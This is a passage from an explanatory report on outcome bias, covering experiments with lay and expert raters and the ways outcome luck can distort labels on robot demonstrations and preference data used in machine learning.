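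People are also poor judges of whether an outcome has influenced them. Four of the eight people in the 1988 study said it had not, but their ratings still differed by outcome, with average gaps of 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43.

### When the worse-rated decision was the better one

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these tests of the bypass case in *Twin-2K-500*. They gave the physician's version to 2,058 American adults in the first of four survey waves and again in the fourth, which opened about four weeks later. Each person saw the same version both times.

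| Version | Stated risk of death | First wave | Fourth wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation succeeded | 8% | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| The patient died | 2% | 0.88 | 1.04 |

The full question states an 8% risk of death in the success version and 2% in the failure version, and Toubia and colleagues mention that the risk was higher when the operation succeeded. The physician whose patient died had taken a quarter of the risk for the same benefit. Counting only years of life, the operation with a 2% risk gives an average of 14.7 years, compared with 13.8 for the one with an 8% risk. People rated the better decision lower, by 0.78 points in the first wave and 0.60 in the fourth.

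Because the two versions differ in risk as well as outcome, neither gap measures the effect of the outcome alone. The lower risk should have raised the rating of the physician whose patient died, so the outcome itself probably moved the ratings by more than 0.78 points. It is impossible to tell how much more, because no group read about a 2% risk and a success. The survey also labeled some points on the scale differently from the earlier studies (the top rating became "an excellent decision"), which is another reason not to compare its gaps directly with the 1.36 points from 2023.

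### A bonus for success or a penalty for failure

Comparing ratings after good and bad outcomes can't show whether success raised one or failure lowered the other. To separate the two effects, *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) added a version of each story with no outcome. In the study, 46 parents of young children rated decisions by other parents who had gone against the advice of an authority figure, on a scale from 1 for the worst possible decision to 7 for the best. The average rating was 3.44 without an outcome, 4.19 after a good one and 2.58 after a bad one, so success raised ratings by about 0.75 points and failure lowered them by about 0.86.

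The balance was very different from one story to another.

| Subject of the decision | Bonus for a good outcome | Penalty for a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational sport | 1.59 | 0.76 |
| Starting school | 0.63 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| Car sickness | 0.44 (not significant) | 1.39 |
| Vaccination | 0.39 | 0.11 (not significant) |

Damnjanović and colleagues had expected failure to have the stronger effect, and it did in two of the four stories. In the vaccination story, failure could hardly lower the ratings, because the parents already gave the decision not to vaccinate an average of 1.37 without knowing the outcome, and the lowest possible rating was 1.

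Expectations may also matter, since a parent who thought a decision would probably turn out fine had more to learn from a failure than from a success, but the experiment didn't measure them. Some shifts in the table may not be bias, because an outcome can be fair evidence of how risky an everyday decision was unless the story gives the odds.

Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a version of the bypass case without an outcome, so nobody can tell how much of the gap in their ratings was a bonus for success and how much was a penalty for failure. In the explanations that participants wrote in 2023, 73 of the 353 people who read about a success mentioned the outcome as a reason for their rating, compared with 43 of the 352 who read about a failure. This hints that the bonus was larger, but the evidence is weak because people may find it easier to admit that they gave credit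 for a good result than that they blamed someone for a bad one.

### Cases with little or no effect

One pair of cases in the first experiment showed no outcome bias. A physician orders a test for a foot infection, although the test is so inaccurate that the best course is to treat the patient whatever the result. The test comes back negative, and the physician prescribes an antibiotic anyway. Participants rated the decision to order the test 1.15 on average when the patient was cured and 1.20 when the patient was not. The test hadn't affected the treatment, so it couldn't have affected the cure, and participants may have recognized this. With 20 people and one pair of cases, the result could equally be chance. Aiyer and colleagues replicated only the heart operation case, so their larger sample can't show which explanation is right.

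In the fourth experiment, participants predicted lower competence after a success (73.0) than after a failure (73.6) for one liver operation. The difference is tiny, and more people favored the successful physician than the unsuccessful one, so it isn't a convincing counterexample to outcome bias.

A computer simulation of the participants in the survey by Toubia and colleagues also produced a null result. The team gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, each person's answers to other questions and had it answer the bypass question as that person would. The simulated people all approved of the operation, with no significant difference between the two versions. But the same simulations were unusually favorable to medicine in general. Only 4% of them refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death, compared with about 45% of the real participants. If the model approves of nearly every medical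 decision, the outcome has little chance to make a difference, so the null result is weak evidence that the model judges decisions more fairly than people do. Anyone who studied only the simulations would also have missed the real participants' outcome bias.

### Why the outcome changes the rating

Baron and Hershey proposed that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side. If a patient dies during surgery, the risk of death seems an important argument against operating, even to a rater who tries to ignore the death. To test this, they asked participants in the second and third experiments to rate the importance of various arguments, such as that the operation might cause death, which would be worse than living ten more years. For each decision, they subtracted the total importance of the arguments against it from the total for the arguments in favor, and checked whether the difference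 was higher after a good result.

The rated importance of the arguments was higher when a physician chose surgery, but not significantly higher when the patient chose it or when the decision concerned an X-ray. For gambles, it was higher after a win than after a loss, but didn't clearly depend on the result of the option not taken. Decision ratings showed outcome bias in all these cases, so attention to arguments can't be the full explanation. Even where the importance ratings did differ, attention may not have caused the bias, because participants rated each decision first and could have chosen the importance ratings to match.

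The explanations that participants wrote in 2023 offer some further support. Some objected that the physician should have left the choice to the patient, which is an equally valid objection whether or not the operation succeeds. But 29 of the 175 people who read that the operation failed raised an ethical concern, compared with 16 of the 177 who read that it succeeded. The bad outcome seems to have led people to look for faults they would otherwise have overlooked or forgiven.

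Known odds should leave little room for hindsight bias. Aiyer and colleagues also required participants to give the death rate correctly before they rated the decision, so forgetting the number can't explain their result. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey also varied how certain the risk was. In some cases the risk of death was 8%, while in others one study put it at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to trust either more. A participant with hindsight bias could easily favor the 12% study after a death and the 4% study after a success, so hindsight bias should have made the outcome matter more in the uncertain cases. The outcome had about the same effect on ratings of the decisions in both kinds of case. For predictions of competence, the average gap was about 7 points when the risk was uncertain and 1 point when it was known, but the difference was not statistically significant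 with so few participants. Hindsight bias may add to the effect when the odds are vague, but people also show outcome bias when the odds are clear.

People may also judge a decision by what they think others would do. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. The average answer was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure, and in an exploratory analysis this difference accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias. As with the importance of arguments, participants answered this question after rating the decision, so their rating could have influenced their answer. Participants also held the decision maker less responsible after a failure (an average of 5.51 out of 7) than after a success (6.01), and responsibility didn't help to explain the bias.

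Some people may believe that luck is a personal trait, like skill. Baron and Hershey mention Langer's 1975 experiments, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves. One of Baron and Hershey's own participants defended judging by outcomes because a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief would explain why many participants in the fifth experiment wanted a lucky student to draw the next card, but they could have had other reasons, and Baron and Hershey didn't test the explanation directly. If this belief were the main cause of outcome bias, one might expect outcomes to affect predictions of competence more than ratings of a single past decision. In the fourth experiment, the effect was 3.4% of the length of the scale for predictions and 4.8% for ratings. That comparison isn't conclusive, since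 the analysis left out the people who defended the use of outcomes, who were probably the most likely to believe in lucky physicians.

The explanation that fits the most findings is that people learn a useful rule, that bad outcomes are a sign of bad decisions, and apply it too widely. A person who has relied on this rule for years may keep using it even when a story supplies all the facts. This would explain why the guessers in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game thought that an unlucky agent made less effort in general. It also fits the two weakest effects. A useless test for a foot infection can't cause a failed cure, so the rule gives no reason to blame the person who ordered it. Parents who already have a firm opinion about vaccination have little need for the rule.

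The rule explains less well why the result of the option not taken affects people's judgments. A man who accepts $200 gets the same result whether the gamble he declined would have won or lost, so people have no bad result from which to infer a bad decision. They would have to apply the rule to results that never happened. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because it predicts outcome bias almost everywhere. A better test would use far more than 20 people, keep the odds fixed, and vary only whether the decision could have affected the result, as the foot infection case did by accident.

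## Outcome bias in expert and professional ratings

Most of the people in these experiments judged decisions outside their own line of work. Demonstration labels often come from raters who know the task well, and their skill could protect them from outcome bias. A rater who can judge a choice by examining it has a firm opinion before learning the result, and by Bayes' rule one result should hardly change that opinion. But experts also know more ways for a decision to go wrong, so they can find more faults when a bad result prompts them to look.

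### Supervisors grading doctors in training

Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 people whose job includes this kind of rating. They supervised residents, qualified doctors training as general practitioners in Rotterdam. The supervisors had on average 19.5 years of experience as specialists and 7.9 as supervisors, and their department trains them to give feedback.

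Each supervisor read six short fictional cases in which a resident settles on one of two plausible diagnoses without considering or testing for the other. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. In one case, a patient is short of breath, and the resident assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without thinking of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The patient recovers in one version and gets worse in the other, because it was an embolism. Every supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones. They saw only one version of each case, so nobody could repeat a remembered score, and they didn't know what the study was about.

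Raters scored the resident from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest passing grade in the Netherlands. The same work averaged 6.26, a pass, when the patient recovered and 5.25, a fail, when the patient did not. Dutch graders tend to give scores between 4 and 9, as van Sassen and colleagues point out, so a one-point difference is larger than it looks.

No supervisor scored a case without an outcome, so the bad outcomes may have made supervisors too harsh, or the good ones may have led them to forgive a real mistake. The cases also didn't state any odds, so a supervisor who had just read about an embolism may have felt that the symptoms pointed to one all along. Hindsight bias could therefore account for part of the gap.

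### What a written rationale can check

People who collect ratings sometimes ask for written reasons, hoping that raters who have to explain a score will base it on the decision rather than the outcome. The supervisors wrote such reasons after their first score, listing what the resident had done well and what needed improvement. They then scored the resident again without looking back at the first score.

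About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the process. They made 31% more critical points per case after a bad ending (2.35) than after a good one (1.80), but gave the same amount of praise. The second scores were nearly identical to the first, and the gap between good and bad endings did not shrink.

Someone reading only the comments would conclude that these supervisors had judged the reasoning and ignored the result. The criticism was probably accurate, since the resident had failed to test for an embolism, but the outcome affected how many faults the supervisors wrote down. Because a bad outcome can prompt raters to mention real faults they would otherwise leave out, checking whether each criticism is true won't reveal outcome bias. Comparing rationales for similar decisions with different outcomes could reveal it.

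The 97% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the comments. They counted a comment as about the process unless it referred to or clearly centered on the outcome. "Should have considered an embolism" is a process comment by this rule, even if the supervisor thought of embolisms only because the patient had one.

The unchanged second score is weaker evidence against rationales than it may seem. When the supervisors began to write, they already knew the outcome and had given a score, which they could probably still remember when they scored again. The experiment shows that explaining a score doesn't correct it, but it didn't test whether people score more consistently if they write their reasons before they learn the outcome.

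A checklist of specific errors gives a rater less freedom than an open-ended question, but it didn't prevent outcome bias in an earlier experiment. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, all physicians, to read eight diagnostic cases and pick from a list the cognitive biases that the doctor in each case had shown. The cases were ambiguous, according to the US health agency's summary of the study. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one.

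The raters also barely agreed on which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can't base their ratings on a list of errors they don't reliably recognize, and the outcome is then the clearest information they have. A list of more concrete items, such as whether the doctor ordered a particular test, might work better.

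### Reviews of medical care

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, used real cases instead of invented ones like those the supervisors and diagnosticians judged. They took 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia and wrote a copy of each that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The original cases came from a study of closed malpractice claims, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the anesthesia safety foundation APSF. The claims study relied on reviewers to identify substandard care, so a bias in the reviewers would have affected its conclusions.

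Caplan and colleagues divided the originals and copies at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury in a case was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

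Patients with permanent injuries may have received worse care, but that can't explain why ratings shifted in both directions, since the copies kept the original care. Part of the shift may come from reviewers reasonably inferring that the record leaves out a mistake, such as a delay in noticing trouble. But a reviewer who suspected that something was missing could have answered "impossible to judge".

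None of these studies shows how raters would have judged the same cases without an outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included that comparison in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four emergency cases to Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and 191 took part. Each case came with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, assigned at random. The cases came from an American study by Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011), *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, and were designed to range from excellent to poor care. The table gives the share of physicians who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

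| Case | Intended quality of care | No ending | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 8% | 24% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the effect came from the bad outcome lowering ratings, while in the chest pain case most of it came from the good outcome raising them. Ratings in the chest pain case had little room to fall, as in the vaccination story, but a good outcome tripled the share of raters who approved. The groups were small, so the exact size of this increase is uncertain. Still, these raters would make both kinds of error when labeling, rejecting some good care after bad luck and accepting some poor care after good luck.

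In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, ratings did not differ significantly between endings. Plaum and colleagues suggest that everyone recognized the bad result as a rare event, whichever ending they had read. An expert with a firm opinion ought to respond this way, and the American physicians had done so in the headache case.

Plaum and colleagues also asked physicians how likely a bad outcome had been. For abdominal pain, the average estimate was 14.9% when no outcome was given, 32.4% after a bad outcome and 20.0% after a good one. The physicians had not been told the odds, so they could reasonably have learned something from the outcome. But a physician who would raise the estimate after a bad outcome should lower it after a good one, and these estimates did not fall (the small rise could be chance). For chest pain, the estimates were 49.2%, 62.2% and 38.2%, which looks like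 learning, although physicians would have to be very unsure of the risk for a single patient to change their estimates that much. Hindsight bias therefore probably contributed to the harsh ratings for abdominal pain, while some of the shift for chest pain may have been reasonable.

### Shots that hit the post

Written cases omit much of what a professional would see, and physicians who grade them in a survey have little at stake. Football journalists and coaches, by contrast, watch the whole performance, and a coach who misjudges a player may lose the next match. An ideal test of how they respond to luck would have a player take exactly the same shot twice and use a coin flip to determine whether it counts.

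Gauriot and Page studied shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same spot on the field, according to their article in The Conversation. The two results differ by a few centimeters at the goal frame, and no player can control a shot that finely.

Sports journalists gave much higher match ratings to players whose shots went in, and coaches gave those players more time on the field in the next match. UTS reported that fans also rated them higher. A lucky goal helped a player especially when it was critical to the result or when the player was not yet established in the team. Raters know less about newcomers, so an informative result should change their opinion of newcomers more. They seem to have applied this reasonable rule to a result that carried almost no information,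 which gave newcomers the largest undeserved reward.

The comparison depends on the two groups of shots being alike, and matching them by location doesn't guarantee the same speed, spin or goalkeeper position. A shot that goes in off the post was also, on average, slightly closer to the middle of the goal than one that bounces out, and accurate players might have a few more of those. Suppose that 20% of an accurate player's post shots go in and 18% of an ordinary player's. A goal would then raise the probability that a player is accurate from 50% to 53%. The similar average performance of the two groups doesn't rule out a gap this small, but such a gap couldn't justify a much higher rating.

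Lucky scorers might also play better after the goal, for instance because it gives them confidence, and would then have earned some of their higher ratings. Gauriot and Page report that neither better play after the goal nor better expected play in the next match explains the effect.

It is harder to know what the journalists meant to rate. They may have been rating how much a player contributed to the result, and a goal off the post counts as much as any other. A journalist who wanted to grade the shot itself could use expected goals, a statistic that credits a shot with the chance of scoring from such a position. Coaches have less excuse, because choosing a player for the next match requires a prediction, and the bounce of the ball doesn't help predict how the player will perform. A coach might still play a lucky scorer to please the fans, but a wish to reward effort wouldn't justify favoring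 that player over an unlucky one who tried just as hard.

Raters can also hold a player responsible for the whole team's result. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' assessments of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses. This is a regression discontinuity design, which relies on chance largely deciding which side of the cutoff a close case falls on. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after narrow losses, and turnover among the players tripled. The bias was stronger when the objective measures available to the coaches captured less of what a player had done. It was also stronger for high performers, which is surprising if firm opinions protect raters from the bias, since coaches should have good evidence about their best players. Coaches may expect those players to decide close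 matches and blame them when the team loses.

Brox and Lechner (2024), in *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, found a related error with a different cause. How well a player's teammates shoot affects both the manager's decisions about that player and outside experts' ratings. For example, a midfielder will look better for making the same pass to a better striker. A teammate's shooting is mostly outside the player's control, though it isn't all luck.

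### Auditors who investigate and find nothing

Auditors often have to make decisions that are right even though they uncover no problem. An auditor who notices that two figures in a company's accounts are inconsistent should investigate, a habit the profession calls professional skepticism. Sometimes the auditor finds that the accounts are misstated. At other times the figures have an innocent explanation and the extra hours have pushed the audit over budget, but the auditor can't know beforehand which it will be.

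In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) gave evaluators descriptions of staff who had shown appropriate skepticism. The evaluators rewarded staff who had found a misstatement and penalized those who had not. According to IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, this happened even when the staff member had kept the superior informed throughout, and even when the evaluators had themselves approved the extra work. An evaluator who has followed an investigation and agreed to it before knowing the result has less reason to suspect that the auditor overlooked something.

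The overspent budget seemed a likely cause of the outcome effect. Evaluators might take the overrun for inefficiency unless the auditor found a misstatement, which would excuse it. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a research note also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, therefore tested a simple remedy in which the audit's budget file formally attributed the extra hours to the auditor's skepticism. The outcome effect appeared in all three of their studies, and the remedy didn't reduce it. Evaluators apparently held the result against the auditor even when they understood why the work had run over.

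Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that there was a penalty. In two experiments with practicing auditors, they separated the effect of being skeptical from the effects of the result and of going over budget. They found the usual gap between auditors who found a misstatement and those who did not. But in their analysis, supervisors rewarded those who found a misstatement and did not penalize the others, even when the work had gone over budget.

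Both teams agree that luck changes the ratings, so ranking people by them puts investigators who happened to find a problem first. They disagree about whether there is also a penalty that puts investigators who found nothing below people who never investigated. If there is, an auditor who wants a good review may do better to ignore odd figures. If there is only a bonus for finding a problem, looking into them is still worthwhile.

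An employer could try to offset the bias by rewarding justified skepticism that finds nothing. But in three experiments described by North Carolina State University (2021), Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that auditors who received such a reward could become less skeptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. They saw the reward as a better result than they had expected and became more cautious about risking it. *A Matter of Perspective*, a conference paper on evaluations of staff auditors, reports that perspective-taking, or considering a situation from another person's position, significantly reduced outcome bias in supervisors. It used the same situation as the earlier experiments, with appropriate skepticism and no misstatement, so the failure of the budget note doesn't show that outcome bias in evaluators is impossible to reduce.

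### Effect sizes and experience

These studies used different scales, but a rough conversion makes some of the medical results comparable. It assumes that physicians' opinions of a case follow a bell curve and that each physician calls the care adequate if their opinion is above a fixed cutoff. Under these assumptions, a drop from 88% to 44% means the whole curve moved down by about 1.3 standard deviations.

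| Raters | Material | Gap between better and worse results | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians and general practitioners | Abdominal pain | 44 percentage points | About 1.3 |
| The same | Trauma | 34 percentage points | About 1.2 |
| The same | Chest pain | 19 percentage points | About 0.9 |
| The same | Headache | Not significant | Not calculated |
| Anesthesiologists | Injuries under anesthesia | 28 to 31 percentage points | At least 0.7 |
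| Supervisors | Residents' diagnoses | 1.01 points on a scale from 1 to 10 | Below 0.9 |

The figure for anesthesiologists is a minimum because a 28-point shift requires the smallest movement of the curve when the shift is centered on 50%. The figure for supervisors is a maximum because it uses the spread of supervisors' average scores, which vary less than single scores.

Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.1 standard deviations when members of the public judged the physician's decision in the bypass case, and 0.8 when they judged the patient's. Doctors who judged medical work were therefore affected about as much as lay people, except when the care was excellent. Expertise may still affect outcome bias itself, because the bypass case stated the odds while the professionals had to estimate them. The professionals' gaps therefore probably include more hindsight bias and more fair inference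 from the outcome.

Evidence is mixed on whether experience reduces outcome bias within a profession. Plaum and colleagues report that years of clinical experience made no difference, and that Gupta and colleagues had found the same in the United States. But the Dutch analysis they describe tested whether experienced physicians gave different ratings overall. A physician could be less sensitive to the outcome and still give the same average rating, so a better test would compare the gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes at different levels of experience. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liaw and colleagues on medical decisions, in which outcome bias was weaker among more senior people. But they also cite a 2021 study by Fan, Cao and Yang in which the bias was stronger among people who identified more with their profession.

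## How outcomes enter the labels on demonstrations

Raters in the medical and sports studies all gave similar labels, a score or verdict on finished work. People who prepare demonstrations for machine learning use at least six kinds of label, and what they know about the outcome depends on the kind.

| Label | Who gives it | What they have usually seen | How it affects training |
|---|---|---|---|
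| Success flag | The operator, a later rater or an automatic check | The end of the episode | Keeps or drops the episode, or supplies a reward |
| Skill grade | Someone who knows the demonstrator's work | Many past episodes and their results | Gives all of that person's recordings the same weight |
| Score or confidence value | A rater | The whole recording | Gives recordings with higher scores more weight |
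| Ranking | A rater | Two or more recordings or short clips, with or without the ending | Trains a model of what people prefer, which can then score other recordings |
| Step label | A rater or a trained model | Anything from the next second to the rest of the episode | Marks single actions as good or bad |
| Place in an expert set | Whoever assembles the data | The demonstrators' reputation or past results | Gives everything in the set full weight |

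A success flag records the outcome by design, so it misleads only when someone uses it to grade how well the demonstrator acted. Skill grades and quality scores are meant to measure that, but knowing the outcome can bias the rating. Anyone can check a success flag against the video, but nobody can tell from a score of 6 that the rater would have given a 7 if a mug hadn't fallen during the task.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls an observed label a *proxy* when it stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Its examples include the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need and a supervisor's review as a proxy for job performance. The cost is a recorded fact, like a success flag, and the review is somebody's judgment, like a quality score. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that data contain an outcome only for the option somebody chose. A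 recording of a rim grip that worked can't show whether the handle would have worked too. Their framework leaves out sequential tasks, which add a further difficulty because a single flag has to stand for the many decisions in an episode.

### From a success flag to a label on every step

Success flags are common in robotics (the large demonstration data set DROID has them), and they have uses beyond filtering episodes. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence turns one flag per episode into a label on each step. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, which produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. In their experiments, robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes.

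People decide whether an episode succeeded. For the success rates in the paper, raters judged each episode on several quality measures, and the team combined their answers into one flag. The definition of success is also partly a choice. A double espresso counted as a success if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. A T-shirt normally had to be folded and stacked within the same time limit, but one experiment also required the collar to face up, so a fold that met the normal definition could fail. Because the flag depends partly on judgment, a rater deciding whether a fold is good enough could be biased in the same way as a rater giving a score.

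RECAP turns the flag into step labels through three calculations.

1. Each step costs one point, and a failed episode loses a large additional amount at the end. The sum from any step to the end of the episode is called the *return* from that step.
2. A second model, the value model, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from all the recorded episodes, so its prediction is roughly an average over similar situations.
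3. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went after it than the value model had predicted. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" along with that example during training, and otherwise "Advantage: negative".

The policy learns from examples of both kinds, and its users then give it the positive text to get the better behavior. Amin and colleagues chose this method over weighted imitation because weighted imitation discards much of the data or gives it very little weight. They set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in pre-training, the first phase of training, and usually about 40% of the robot's own attempts did later.

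How much luck affects a step's label depends on how many future steps the calculation includes. In pre-training, it uses the actual result of the whole episode. Later, it uses only the next 50 steps, or one second at the robot's 50 commands per second, and the value model estimates the rest.

```
Pre-training:  actual return to the end  -  predicted return now

Later:         reward over the next 50 steps
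               + predicted return after them  -  predicted return now
```

In the mug example, suppose that a successful lift has a return of −100 and a failed one −400, and that demonstrators use each grip half the time. An accurate value model therefore predicts a return of −220 before the grip. The handle grip succeeds 80% of the time, for an average return of −160, and the rim grip succeeds 40% of the time, for an average of −280. The handle grip's average is 60 points above the prediction, and the rim grip's is 60 points below it. The table gives the advantage of the grip when the mug stays in the gripper for at least 50 steps.

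| Grip | What happened later | Advantage using the whole episode | Advantage using 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | Mug reached the shelf | +120 | +60 |
| Handle | Mug fell | −180 | +60 |
| Rim | Mug reached the shelf | +120 | −60 |
| Rim | Mug fell | −180 | −60 |

With a threshold of zero, the whole-episode calculation labels each grip with its episode's success flag. The 50-step calculation gives the correct label in all four cases because it replaces the actual ending with an average over many endings. But if the value model predicts the same return for a mug held by the handle and one held by the rim, both grips get an advantage of zero and therefore the same label. And if the mug slips within the 50 steps, luck still affects the label.

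Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the whole-episode version is noisier. They used it in pre-training because it needs only one prediction per example, and they report that it works well with large amounts of data from varied tasks. That is plausible, since good and bad luck can partly cancel out during training when the data contain many similar situations, although this doesn't make any single label more accurate.

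Luck can also affect a label without changing whether the episode succeeds. Each step subtracts a point, so a shirt that happens to land flat raises the score by shortening the episode. The whole-episode version credits that gain to every step before the shirt landed. Later steps get no such credit, because the value model already predicts a quick finish once the shirt is flat. In a set of demonstrations that nearly all succeed, differences in speed will determine most of the labels.

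### Labels that depend on who acted

RECAP skips the calculation for some human actions. An expert watching the robot can take over by remote control to correct a mistake, and every action in the correction gets a positive label. The team also gives a positive label to all the demonstrations it uses to train the policy on a particular task. In both cases the outcome of the episode can't change the label, so a sensible correction keeps its positive label even if the robot later drops a cup.

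These labels are only as reliable as the experts, because a clumsy correction gets the same label as an excellent one. Amin and colleagues call the rule reasonable on the assumption that experts always provide good corrections, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

Outcomes can still affect the labels earlier, when someone chooses the experts. Suppose a laboratory lets each applicant attempt a task ten times and hires those who succeed at least nine times. One applicant in five is an expert who succeeds 90% of the time, and the others succeed 70% of the time. The test accepts 74% of the experts and 15% of the others. Because there are four times as many of the others, they make up about 45% of the people hired. If the laboratory labels all the recordings by the people it hired as expert demonstrations, the luck of those ten attempts affects the label on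 every demonstration they record afterwards.

A skill grade works in a similar way but has more than two levels. Robomimic, an older collection of robot demonstrations, includes such grades for its operators. A grade can draw on many episodes, so it depends less on luck than a single flag does. But if two operators with the same 80% success rate each make 20 attempts, there is still about a one-in-three chance that their success counts will differ by three or more. An undeserved grade also does more damage than a wrong flag because it applies to every recording by that operator, so the error doesn't average out over many recordings.

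People who grade operators by their results also need to know which operators had harder tasks. An operator who happened to get the wet mugs will have dropped more mugs. The extra drops are bad luck for the operator, even if each one was easy to predict from the state of the mug.

### Scores and confidence values

A rater who scores a single recording is in nearly the same position as the supervisors in Rotterdam, who read a resident's case to the end before grading it. Some training methods use such scores directly. In 2019, for example, Wu and colleagues proposed learning from imperfect demonstrations labeled with confidence scores.

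Whether a biased score is harmful depends on how training uses it. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 70%, a rater who starts out 50% confident that a choice was sound should be 56% confident after a success and 25% confident after a failure. If training uses these numbers as weights, a successful recording counts 2.25 times as much as a failed one. If the rater overreacts and answers 80% and 10%, the successful recording counts eight times as much as the failed one.

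If training instead keeps every recording with a confidence above 50%, the two raters have the same effect, because both keep the success and drop the failure. The bias then matters for recordings that the rater had good reason to trust. A rater who was 80% sure that a choice was sound should still be 57% sure after a failure, so the recording should be kept. If the rater overreacts and their confidence falls to 40%, it is dropped. With a cutoff, outcome bias therefore removes some good demonstrations that ended badly and keeps some poor ones that ended well, but leaves many other recordings unaffected.

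Language systems have used human scores for years. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes several formats, including yes-or-no judgments, numerical scores, rankings and written comments. In some of the systems it covers, developers filtered the data, training a dialogue or translation model only on outputs that people had marked as good. According to the survey, people also find it hard to reduce a complex output to one number, which makes their scores variable and subjective. A rater who is unsure how to score something may rely more on the most obvious cue, which in a recording is often the ending.

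Luck can affect scores more in some tasks than in others. Raters judge a translation directly, so little can happen afterwards to distort the score. In a math problem, a writer can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Luck can matter most in robot episodes, because objects slip and roll in ways the operator can't fully control.

### Rankings and the reasons behind them

Raters often find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to score each one. T-REX, a 2019 method, learned from ranked demonstrations, and many later systems use comparisons of short clips. Training a model on these comparisons requires assuming why raters prefer one clip to another. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip.

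*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, rather than the one with the higher partial return. The regret of an action is the expected return from acting optimally, minus the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. An optimal action has zero regret however it turns out, so regret measures decision quality. Partial return, which measures results, can rank buying a winning lottery ticket above a sensible decision not to buy one.

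One of their proofs uses a small gamble. A safe action always pays 0. A risky action pays a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5, so the safe action is better. The table shows which clip someone who always follows the rule would prefer in each comparison.

| Clips compared | By result, with either prize | By regret, prize of 11 | By regret, prize of 9 |
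|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action that won, safe action | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| Risky action that lost, safe action | Safe | Risky | Safe |
| Risky action that won, risky action that lost | The win | No preference | No preference |

Rankings by result are the same for both prizes. They show that winning is better than losing but not by how much, so even an unlimited number of them can't reveal whether the risk was worth taking. Rankings by regret do reveal this. The problem is less severe if people sometimes choose the worse result when the difference is small, because how often they do so gives some information about its size.

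Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out how people choose. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the trip. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, and some squares had coins or roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had not understood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

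The team used a loss to measure how well each rule predicted these preferences, with lower values meaning better predictions. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond roughly to assigning probabilities of 54% and 57% to the choice a person made. Regret therefore described the preferences better, although much of what people chose remained unexplained.

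Every move in the game had a fixed result, so a good decision always led to a good position. Because the game involved no luck, this finding isn't evidence that people rank decisions fairly and ignore luck. In a game like this, the regret of a clip depends only on the rewards in it and on how much the van's prospects changed between the start and the end. People who cared only about results would also prefer clips with low regret, as long as they counted the van's final position as part of the result.

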